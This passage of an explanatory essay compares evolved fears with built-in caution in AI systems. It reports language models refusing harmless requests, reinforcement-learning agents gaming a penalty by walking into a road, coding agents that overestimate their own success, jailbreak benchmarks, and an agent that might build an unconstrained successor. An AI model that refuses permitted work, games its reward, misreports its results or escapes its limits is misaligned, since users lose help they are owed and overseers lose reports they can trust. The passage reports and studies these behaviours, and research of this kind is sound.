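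These results share a weakness with Armfield's ratings of animals. Slovic's group mostly analysed each hazard's average rating, which hides disagreements between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the same qualities explain far less about why one person worries more about nuclear power than another. Ratings of dread may also partly repeat the perceived risk they are supposed to explain, since someone who thinks a hazard very risky will naturally say they dread it.

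People seem to respond to radiation more as something other people have done to them than as a kind of infection. If fear of nuclear power came from an ancient aversion to contagion, as a defender of narrow evolved fears might argue, radioactivity should disgust people as rotting food does. *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* reports a survey of 660 people in which toxic substances and radioactivity provoked mainly fear and anger, with little disgust. Pictures of the pandemic provoked both fear of disease and disgust at things such as used masks.

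### Disasters with someone to blame

Anger may explain another result that goes against the mismatch claim. Shapouri, Martin and Omid Arhami compared pictures of natural disasters, such as floods, with pictures of technological ones. The pictures came from standard sets used in psychology experiments, and they used existing ratings of how unpleasant and how arousing volunteers found each one. The volunteers found the technological disasters slightly less arousing but significantly more unpleasant.

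Natural disasters kill and injure more people and do more financial damage, so people were not simply responding to the harm each kind of disaster does overall. But they may have been responding to the harm shown in the particular photographs. Shapouri acknowledges that a better study would measure how severe each pictured disaster was.

Shapouri suggests that the evolutionary age of a disaster partly shapes how people feel about it. It would be strange, however, for natural selection to make people dislike evolutionarily recent kinds of disaster more, and blame is a more likely explanation. He cites 2014 work by Siegrist and Sütterlin in which people judged the same kind of outcome more severely when humans had caused it. A dam that bursts because an engineer was careless upsets people in a way that a flooding river does not. Blame would make people rate technological disasters as more severe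 whatever their evolutionary age, and it would apply equally to an ancient village that burned because a neighbour left a fire unattended.

The difference in arousal fits the theory of ancestral threats better, but it was small. If unpleasantness rises with blame while arousal depends more on immediate danger, the two measures could easily give different results for which disaster people fear more.

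### Surveys about newer technologies

Nuclear power has produced electricity since the 1950s, so much of the public has grown up with it. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans favoured its use, close to the highest figure Gallup has recorded. If caution is aimed at the unknown in general, support should grow as a technology becomes familiar. But worries about energy supply and climate change could also explain the growth, and support fell for several years before it rose again.

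Self-driving cars are a clearer case of a new hazard that resembles a familiar one. The American Automobile Association reported in 2025 that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier, while 13% said they would trust one, up from 9%. Most of these drivers ride in ordinary cars every day, although many thousands of Americans die in road crashes each year.

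Researchers at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer crashes with injuries per mile than human drivers in the same cities, over about 57 million miles. The company has an interest in the result. That distance is also too short to show much about deaths, because American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles. But the evidence on injuries suggests that people are wrong to fear driverless taxis more than ordinary driving.

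The public and specialists disagree about artificial intelligence, much as they do about nuclear power. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. This gap does not show that the public is too afraid. Researchers could check the judgments of Slovic's experts against yearly deaths, but AI has no comparable measure, and much of the worry is about harms that have not happened. Pew's experts also work in the field, so they know more about it but have a stake in its success. Members of the public who say they are concerned may be thinking of their jobs rather than of injury.

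### Too little and too much

Measured by deaths, Americans probably fear driving too little. After the attacks of September 2001, many people were afraid to fly and drove instead, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra driving caused about 1,500 deaths over the following year. Other researchers have questioned how much extra driving there was, so the number is uncertain. But these people chose the more dangerous way to travel, because a long journey by car is far more likely to kill someone than the same journey by airliner.

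People may fear their own guns too little, even if they fear a stranger's gun about enough or too much. They notice a gun as fast as they notice a snake, sweat about as much at pictures of either, and rank handguns near the top of a list of risks. Yet in 2023 nearly two thirds of Americans told Gallup that having a gun in the house makes it safer. Studies find that people with access to a gun are about three times as likely to die by suicide as people without it. Some of that difference could come from people who buy a gun because they already intend to kill themselves, but it is large enough that access itself is probably dangerous.

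Electricity is harder to judge. The public ranked its risk lower than the experts did, but the remaining danger comes mostly from damaged equipment and overhead lines, so making people nervous around ordinary outlets would do little good. A little more caution about X-rays might be reasonable, since patients rarely refuse scans they do not need.

Nuclear power is the strongest candidate for a modern hazard that people fear too much. Estimates that include the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima put its toll at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Scientists dispute how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill, but even a toll ten times higher would leave nuclear power far safer than coal. Death rates don't include the harm of making a region uninhabitable, so someone who cares about that has a reason to worry more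 than the rates suggest, though perhaps not enough to prefer coal.

Snakes are the example mismatch explains best, at least in places such as London, where people who will never meet a cobra can still have a phobia of them. People tend to underrate modern hazards that are familiar, useful and under their own control, and to overrate those that are new, potentially catastrophic and controlled by someone else. Cars and nuclear reactors are both too recent for evolution to have shaped a fear of either, so their age cannot explain why people are relaxed about one and alarmed by the other.

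## Built-in avoidance of known hazards in AI systems

Unlike natural selection, engineers who build an AI system can decide in advance which dangers it should avoid, and some have borrowed the idea of instinct to do so. Most of their systems avoid only specific hazards, so it matters how they behave when they meet a hazard that was not part of their training.

### Why trial and error needs a safeguard

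In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, chooses the actions. To discover better actions, the agent has to try some that its policy would not have picked, and the standard method is to add random noise to its choices. This is harmless in a video game, but a factory robot that moves at random could injure people nearby.

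Programmers can subtract reward whenever an agent does something dangerous, but then the agent has to do the dangerous thing before it can learn to avoid it. Ohman and Mineka saw the same problem for animals learning about predators. The reward penalty is also hard to set. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe actions anyway, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

In 2016 Zachary Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of an imminent catastrophe, and included this "intrinsic fear" in the agent's training. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues built a "shield" that corrects any action that would break a safety rule, but people must first write the rules in formal logic.

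### An instinct shaped by simulated evolution

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, split the agent into two networks. The policy network learns throughout the agent's lifetime, while the *instinct network* stays fixed and can override dangerous actions. As a biological precedent, they cited Hoehl and colleagues' study of six-month-olds, who they said have a "congenital fear" of spiders and snakes. The infants' pupils widened, but that is not enough to show a congenital fear.

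Both networks receive the same information at each step. The policy network proposes an action. The instinct network proposes an action of its own and a number *s* between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then moves by

*s* × (policy's action) + (1 − *s*) × (instinct's action)

When *s* is close to 1, the policy is in control, and when it is close to 0, the instinct is.

Training used two nested loops. The inner loop was a lifetime, in which an agent explored for 2,000 steps, updated its policy by reinforcement learning, and then made a final trip toward a goal. Its score depended on how close it came and how often it had entered a hazard along the way. The outer loop imitated natural selection. In each generation, 480 agents went through four lifetimes each, one for each of four goals. The best-scoring tenth became parents, and slightly mutated copies of them made up the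 next generation. Offspring inherited their parent's starting policy, not what it had learned, and the instinct network changed only by mutation.

The agents moved around a flat area with four no-go zones. Eight range-finders detected the zones, but nothing showed the agent where the goal was, so it had to work that out from the reward. Each step inside a zone cost 10 points, far more than being a long way from the goal. These are the averages from 20 repetitions:

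| Agent | Score for approaching the goal (nearer 0 is better) | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without any instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Untrained policy, no instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved pair with the instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with an untrained policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Violations fell from 75.9 to 0.05 with the instinct. Agents that had evolved without one were just as safe but often failed to reach the goal. The instinct's advantage was that it let the agent learn where to go without giving up safety.

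The result for an untrained policy, in the last row of the table, is less encouraging: the instinct cut violations by more than half, but 33 remained. The instinct had evolved alongside one particular policy and probably came to depend on how that policy behaved near hazards.

This safety also came only after hundreds of simulated agents per generation had blundered into the zones. The final test used the same four goals as evolution, and Grbic and Risi assumed that the hazards were the same in every task, so the agents met nothing new.

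### Moving an instinct to another task

Running one learning loop inside another takes a lot of computing. Grbic and Risi dropped the evolutionary loop in their next paper, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021). They trained the instinct network on a single task where mistakes did not matter, then reused it on others. The tasks came from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulations for research on safe exploration. The agent drives around a flat surface dotted with blue circles. It can cross them, but every step inside one counts against it.

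Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a target with no hazards present. They then froze the policy, added 24 hazards, and trained the instinct network to intervene. The policy had not been trained with hazards, so it often drove into them, which gave the instinct network many examples to learn from. This time the instinct network also received the policy's proposed action as an input, because it would later have to work with an unfamiliar policy.

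An instinct that always took control could keep the agent perfectly safe by never letting it go anywhere. To prevent this, Grbic and Risi gave the instinct network the following reward at each step:

(1 − *h* × *H*) × *m* × *r* × *D*

Here *h* is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, *m* is the policy's share of control, and *r* is positive when the agent gets closer to the target. *H* and *D* are constants, set at 100 and 15. Outside a hazard, the network earns more for progress toward the target when it leaves the policy in control. Inside one, the first factor becomes −99, so the same progress brings a large penalty. The formula also rewards an agent inside a hazard for moving away from the target, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. This may not have mattered much, since the frozen policy was good at heading for the target.

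They then paired the instinct with untrained policies on two new tasks. In one, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight scattered hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared this pairing with a policy that started from scratch and with one that had practised on the first task but had no instinct.

On the button task, the agent with an instinct had a median of 608 collisions in a training run of about 65 million steps, far fewer than either comparison agent. On the box task it avoided hazards almost completely, while both others had large spikes of collisions during training. All three performed the tasks about equally well in the end, although the agent with the instinct was more careful and scored slightly lower on the buttons. Practice on the first task reduced collisions a good deal even without an instinct,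 so experience accounts for some of the caution.

The tasks and the layout of the hazards were new, but the hazards were the same blue circles, and the agent detected them with sensors that responded to nothing else. Safety Gym also includes moving obstacles, which Grbic and Risi left out. The instinct would presumably not have helped the agent avoid a danger that those sensors did not detect.

### Learning a fear from a few examples

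The wild-reared monkeys in Mineka's experiments passed on their fear of snakes to others, who could learn it without being bitten. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with an agent in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They used Sidewalk, a simulated pavement beside a road, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. If it steps into the road, the episode ends with no penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that anything went wrong.

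The researchers collected 38 three-image sequences of an agent approaching the road, the dangerous behavior, and 38 of an agent moving some other way. They trained a neural network with a memory to tell the two kinds apart. While a new agent learned to move around, the network compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples. If the estimated probability of the dangerous behavior passed a threshold, the agent lost reward in proportion to that probability.

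Without the fear signal, agents lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. With it, they averaged 129 at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60 and 108 at 0.95. With an earlier version of the signal, which used single images and had no threshold, they averaged only 61. That version took away a little reward at every step, so the quickest way for the agent to stop losing reward was to walk into the road.

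Sanchez and colleagues' agent survived longer but almost never reached the goal. Its average reward for doing so was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for methods that start from a known optimal policy. They nevertheless say that the agent can "solve" environments like this one. The test used the same road as the examples.

A follow-up paper, *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), used 26 examples of each kind. Agents on the sidewalk lasted 142 steps on average instead of 117, and this time the researchers said plainly that the agent does not solve the environment. They added a racing game in which touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty. Rewarding the agent for resembling examples of driving in the centre of the track extended the average drive from 33 steps to 88, although the car earned less of the game's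 own reward. Penalizing it for resembling examples of driving off the track did not help, and drives lasted only 18 to 25 steps.

Each environment had its own examples, so neither paper tests whether a fear learned in one place carries over to a new danger elsewhere. The stored fear also cannot undergo extinction, so the penalty continues even if the environment shows the feared behaviour is harmless. Seligman thought prepared fears resisted extinction in this way, but the researchers list it as a limitation.

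These agents have nothing like a selective association either. If the examples had shown an agent coming to harm beside a flower bed, the network would presumably have learned to penalise flower beds just as readily.

### Fear signals in driving, and a reflex that backfired

Several research groups have built fear signals into self-driving systems. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticise an earlier method, FNI-RL, because its fear signal depends only on the current situation, and two scenes can look alike even when a neighbouring car is about to turn in only one of them. Their system predicts how nearby cars will move over the next few steps and computes its fear signal from the prediction. When the signal is mild, the car follows its normal policy, and when it is strong, an emergency policy takes over. They report more successful trips and steadier behaviour across intersections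 of varying difficulty. However, the hazard was always a collision with another vehicle, so the system faced new situations but not new kinds of danger.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes a little closer to general caution, because its signal also rises when the outcome of an action is highly uncertain. The method limits the average level of fear instead of forbidding particular actions.

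An instinct can also do harm if the agent's circumstances differ from those its designers had in mind. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) reports an experiment in which two e-pucks, small wheeled robots, had to find each other. The researchers expected innate reflexes to help simulated evolution, but all three versions with reflexes did worse than a plain neural network. Robots with the obstacle-avoidance reflex treated their partner as an obstacle just when the two needed to come together. When the researchers let evolution adjust the priorities, it weakened the reflex.

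*EnvTrap* (2026) is a closer test of unfamiliar hazards, using robots whose controller turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers trained a guard model on examples of hazards, then had GPT-5 invent scenes, none of them in the guard's training, in which an ordinary task would cause an accident. With the guard, the rate at which the robots triggered the traps fell from 84.2% to 24.2%, while their success rate in safe scenes fell by 7.5 percentage points. The benefit is large, but the claim is only that the guard works on new examples. All the hazards were spatial, and in at least one of the new tasks, involving a door that swings through the robot's surroundings, the danger arose in the same way as in *EnvTrap*'s own set.

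*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) points out that developers usually train a robot to act first and add safety later by showing it examples of unsafe behaviour. That leaves open how a robot could avoid dangers for which nobody can ethically collect examples. The paper proposes simulating such dangers and having the robot stop or hand control to a person when it detects an unfamiliar situation.

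### Does a trained refusal cover harms that nobody listed?

Developers of language models also train caution in advance. In the simplest method, they collect harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or harassment, and pair each with a refusal. They then train the model further on these pairs. People still have to write the list of harms, though it is much longer than a robot's.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested how a model handles kinds of harm left out of its safety training. They first trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful, without any safety training. Then they trained copies of it on 500 examples of good responses to harmful requests, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. For some copies, every harmful request concerned harassment, and the researchers removed any that also concerned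 weapons. For others, the harmful requests all concerned illegal acts, and none concerned misinformation.

The narrowly trained copies did significantly better than the original on a benchmark of many kinds of harm, including the kinds the researchers had removed. This held for all four sets of ethical principles they used to write the examples, though some generalized better than others. This is good evidence that refusals can spread beyond the listed harms, at least in a small model.

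But weapons were missing only from the safety examples. The model had surely read about weapons during its original training on large amounts of text, and probably about why people shouldn't help others misuse them. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that such a model can already imitate many characters, and that a few examples bring out a responsible one. If so, refusal should extend best to harms that people have written about, and the experiment provides little evidence about harms that nobody has described.

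In larger evaluations, models are more cautious about some harms than others. *aiXamine* (2026) tested 121 models and compared their scores on different kinds of harm. Grok 3, for instance, scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. The variation was greatest for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing, with an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories. *aiXamine* compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too specifically. The comparison may be right, but outsiders rarely know which harms a company's training covered, so a low score could mean that a category was missing from the training or that it is simply harder.

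AI models' safeguards do not fully cover even well-known harms. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined results from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. Under a strict rule that counted only perfect safety scores, models passed 67% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% on some other safety tests. But a quarter of the HarmBench requests involve copyright, which developers may treat more leniently than requests about chemical weapons.

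Refusing a user's request is also different from behaving safely in general. *The Missing Half* (2026) examined risky behaviour that arises during a model's training, rather than in its answers to users. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on refusals barely reduced these risks, while training on harmful answers unexpectedly lowered them.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also refuse too much. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on harmless requests that look harmful, as well as on truly harmful ones. Two of the 21 also served as judges of the answers. The results varied enormously:

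| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Under Nesse's smoke detector principle, some of these refusals would be an acceptable side effect of safety. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refused more harmless requests should have given fewer unsafe answers. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two was −0.03, or practically none. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, so it seems to be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe, so small differences in the last column mean little.

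*aiXamine* did find a trade-off. Models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of magnitude 0.39. This is compatible with Al Hasan and Biswas's result, because their 21 models are too few to measure a correlation well. The plausible range around their figure runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which includes a trade-off as strong as the one in *aiXamine*.

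Many of the mistaken refusals seem to be reactions to single words or topics. Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. It also refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory. Such reactions resemble the quick, crude check that Ohman and Mineka attributed to the fear module.

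The problem is even worse with spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that models that accept audio refused many harmless requests that sounded harmful. Gemini-2.5 had the highest average refusal rate, at 66.2%. Refusals became less common when the researchers added a written description of the background, so context helped the models tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

Developers can reduce these errors by changing what they train for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training a model based on whether its answer is safe instead of whether the request looks bad, so the model can give a partial or general answer. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, safety stayed the same or improved in every category of harm, and the answers became more helpful. Grbic and Risi's first instinct network similarly steered the agent around hazards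 instead of stopping it.

### Where the comparison with prepared fears breaks down

Grbic and Risi's evolved instinct is the closest of these systems to what Seligman had in mind, because the caution comes from the failures of earlier generations, which the individual never has to repeat. But the agent inherits the avoidance itself, as a rat inherits its avoidance of a chemical in carnivore urine, whereas Mineka's laboratory-reared monkeys seem to have inherited only a readiness to learn. None of these papers tests whether an agent can learn about some hazards more readily than others.

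Language models resemble the human volunteers more than the monkeys, because a model has read about weapons before it first refuses a request, much as a volunteer has heard about snakes before the first shock. Davey's account is a better explanation than an inherited list of dangers when refusal spreads from harassment to weapons.

Refusal also protects someone other than the model. A monkey that fears snakes is less likely to die of a bite, while a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison is in no danger itself. A needless refusal harms the user, so neither harm in Nesse's formula falls on the model. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each, and developers evidently decide differently.

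Developers can also correct a mistake much faster than natural selection, which takes generations. Once someone notices a new kind of harm, a company can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the model. Until then, people who encounter the new harm have only whatever protection carries over from training on known harms.

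## Narrow or general caution when the hazard is new

General caution could protect against a new harm until developers add it to a system's training, but it would also block new things that are harmless. Whether it does better than narrow caution depends on how common new hazards are and how much damage they do.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent can take or refuse an option that yields 1 if it turns out harmless and costs 100 if it turns out harmful. Refusing yields 0. If *p* is the chance of harm, taking the option is worth

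(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

on average, so the agent should take it only when *p* is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. This is Nesse's smoke detector principle, applied to an option instead of a noise.

A narrow agent has a list of cues that mark known hazards. It refuses anything that shows one of these cues and takes everything else. A general agent has no such list and starts by assuming a 10% chance that any unfamiliar thing will do harm. After seeing *n* safe cases of that thing and no harmful ones, it lowers its estimate to 1/(10 + *n*). It refuses the thing until the estimate drops below 1 in 101, which happens when *n* reaches 92.

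Assume that every hazard, listed or new, does harm 5% of the time. Taking it is then worth 1 − 5.05 = −4.05 on average. These are the average results per encounter:

| What the agent meets | Narrow agent | General agent, before 92 safe cases | General agent, after 92 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed hazard | 0 | 0 | −4.05 |
| A new hazard | −4.05 | 0 | −4.05 |
| A new harmless thing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
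| A harmless thing that looks like a listed hazard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The losses in the last column are rare, because a hazard that causes harm 5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of producing 92 safe cases in a row. The narrow agent never learns that the lookalike is harmless.

The narrow agent gains 1 from each harmless new thing and loses 4.05 on each hazard. If a share *q* of new things are hazards, it averages 1 − 5.05*q*, while the general agent gets 0 until it has seen enough safe cases. The narrow agent therefore does better at first only if fewer than about 20% of new things are hazards. If the loss from harm is 10,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to about 0.2%, or one new thing in 500. The general agent also then needs to see far more safe cases, 9,992 in all.

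When 20% of new things are hazards and each hazard does harm 5% of the time, a new thing has a 1% chance of doing harm, so the general agent's starting estimate of 10% is ten times too high. If it had started with the true average, it would have taken new things in the same circumstances as the narrow agent. General caution is therefore worthwhile only if new things are that dangerous, or if nobody can rule that out. Ruling it out gets harder as the possible loss grows, because at a loss of 10,000 even a 1 in 10,000 average chance of harm is too high.

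The example also leaves out where the safe cases come from. An agent that refuses never sees what would have happened, so another agent has to take the risk for a safe case to be observed.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from a mentor who acts first. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It keeps a large collection of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and updates their probabilities with new evidence. To choose a plan, this *pessimistic agent* takes the most probable models in order until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen level β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

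Such an agent would explore very little alone, so it can hand a step over to the mentor, who may be a person or a program the designers already trust. At each step, the agent randomly draws one plausible world-model and one plausible guess about how the mentor behaves, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the mentor's result beats the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every plan is worth 0 in the worst case.

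Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it hands a step over to the mentor falls toward zero. They also proved that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance or know that it would be bad.

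Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One world-model describes the plant correctly. A second is identical except that it predicts zero reward forever once someone opens the valve. Until that happens, the evidence fits both models equally well, so it can't make the second less probable relative to the first. As long as the agent still considers the second model, opening the valve is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose. If the mentor opens the valve and the rewards continue, that rules out the second model.

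For any particular event, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability that the agent gave the correct model at the start, and *c* is the starting probability of the disaster model divided by *w*. Suppose *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand. For a 99% guarantee, β then has to be at least 0.9999999, so the agent has to take almost every conceivable model seriously. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise *w* considerably before the agent takes over.

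The proof assumes that the agent's collections include the true world-model and the mentor's true way of behaving, and that the true reward always stays above some positive minimum. It also assumes that a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The guarantee against catastrophe also depends on a mentor who would never cause one, although the mentor doesn't need to recognise every dangerous action. The agent can be run only with a very simple collection of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

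### Whether a pessimist does too little

An agent that avoids doing anything unprecedented will also avoid causing good things for the first time. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They expect their own agent to do better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could use them. They proved that this can happen in a simple case where the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the larger reward more than half of the time. For complicated environments, they have only informal arguments.

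*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler successor. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward as low as −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying a new scheme. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

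Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent can cause an event for the *n*th time on its own initiative only if

*n* × (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L*/2^(*K* + *C*)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and *C* is a constant. The number of precedents that the agent needs therefore grows almost in proportion to *L*, much as the general agent in the worked example needed 92 safe cases when the loss was 100 and 9,992 when it was 10,000. Each extra bit that it takes to describe an event also doubles the *L* needed to prevent it. The protection is best against simple disasters, and a disaster that takes a long program to recognise could get through.

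Ebtekar and Cohen accept the objection that the agent does too little. It can't tell good new events from bad ones, so it can't take some harmless actions, and it can't achieve results that its mentors can't. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can prove that those mentors are safe. No computer can run this agent exactly, and nobody has tested an approximation. The agent might also build a successor without these limits.

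### How long a mentor has to watch

A supervisor is expensive, so it matters whether the agent can eventually stop asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general it can't. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the supervisor never would. But if the supervisor's behavior belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both fall toward zero.

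This result depends on *local generalization*, the assumption that what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as good in the present one. The more two situations differ, the more the agent can lose by copying. Without a mentor, an agent with no prior knowledge can't do well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell beforehand which is which, and it can't undo the wrong choice.

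Their 2025 agent follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. It seeks high reward as well as safety, and they proved that its average shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks to zero.

How fast the average shortfall shrinks depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The proven limit on the total shortfall after *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). After a million steps, the limit on the average shortfall falls to about 3% of its initial size with one dimension, but only to about 53% with ten. A street or a hospital ward takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee is encouraging in principle but is little help in estimating how quickly a real system could learn to manage alone. The agent might do much better, since the limit covers the worst case.

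### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

In these proofs, the agent has a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Real systems have to estimate this, and they are often overconfident. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that a language model without the relevant knowledge frequently gives a plausible answer instead of abstaining. Retraining it to abstain can make it too cautious.

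The best recent measurements come from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 hard tasks to three models that were then among the most capable. Another copy of the same model reviewed each attempt and estimated the chance that it had worked:

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
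| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers gave successes and failures nearly the same scores, so developers could not correct the overestimates by subtracting a constant. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made halfway through a task were little better. Claude's confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of tasks, about as much when it was succeeding as when it was failing.

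Asking reviewers to look for bugs cut the share of failed attempts they rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%. But the change lowered GPT's estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount, so it didn't help to tell them apart. It may have helped with the other two models, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues measured difficulty, not unfamiliarity, so their results show only that these models often fail to detect when a task is too hard for them.

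Evidence about unfamiliarity is more scattered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites work by Kamath and others in which a model's raw confidence became unreliable when questions came from a different field. A separate program trained to predict the model's errors did better, especially when its training included some questions from outside the original field. This helps with kinds of novelty that developers can sample, but less with others. Robots' errors are also physical. *SAFE* (2025) reports that most leading models that turn camera images and instructions into movement succeed only 30% to 60% of the time when they control real robots and the instructions are unfamiliar. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found that the confidence of such models did not match their success rates, and proposed two simple corrections.

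Confidence is still of some use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which answered 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, was more often wrong when its confidence was low, and declined to answer those questions more often when given the option. Confidence predicted whether it declined about ten times as strongly as the other predictors tested, such as the question's difficulty. However, the researchers had adjusted the confidence scores to match the model's accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers.

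*Conformal prediction* is a more careful way to use confidence. Developers take examples with known answers and choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate. That limit then holds for new cases as long as they come from the same source as the examples, so the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, when an agent needs it most. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) used a version of this method to steer a robot among moving people. It aimed for 99% safety and fell slightly short, and it warns that the method will perform worse if conditions differ from those in the data.

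### Asking for help in practice

Several AI systems already ask for help when they are uncertain or the situation is unfamiliar. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes an earlier method, KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to detect when a robot's planner is unsure of its next action, so that the robot can ask a person. *INSIGHT* extends the idea to movement, where errors often build up gradually and no single decision looks doubtful. *VeriOS* (2025) describes two programs that operate a computer for someone. OS-Kairos asks the user when its confidence falls below a threshold, while GEM asks when a situation looks unlike its training examples. GEM's trigger is closer to general caution, and it could catch cases where the program is confidently wrong. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes a step to a larger one when it is uncertain. This avoids interrupting a person, but something new to the small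 model may be new to the large one too.

An uncertain agent should not always ask an expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains a rule developed by Madras and colleagues, under which the agent asks when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If the expert would do no better, the agent gains nothing by asking, however uncertain it is.

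In the worked example, suppose that 10% of new things are hazards and that a mentor can tell which ones. A narrow agent averages 1 − 0.505, or about 0.5, per new thing. An agent that always asks takes only the harmless 90% and averages 0.9, minus what it loses by asking, so asking is worthwhile if that loss is less than about 0.4. If only 1% of new things are hazards, the loss must be less than about 0.04, because the narrow agent already does well.

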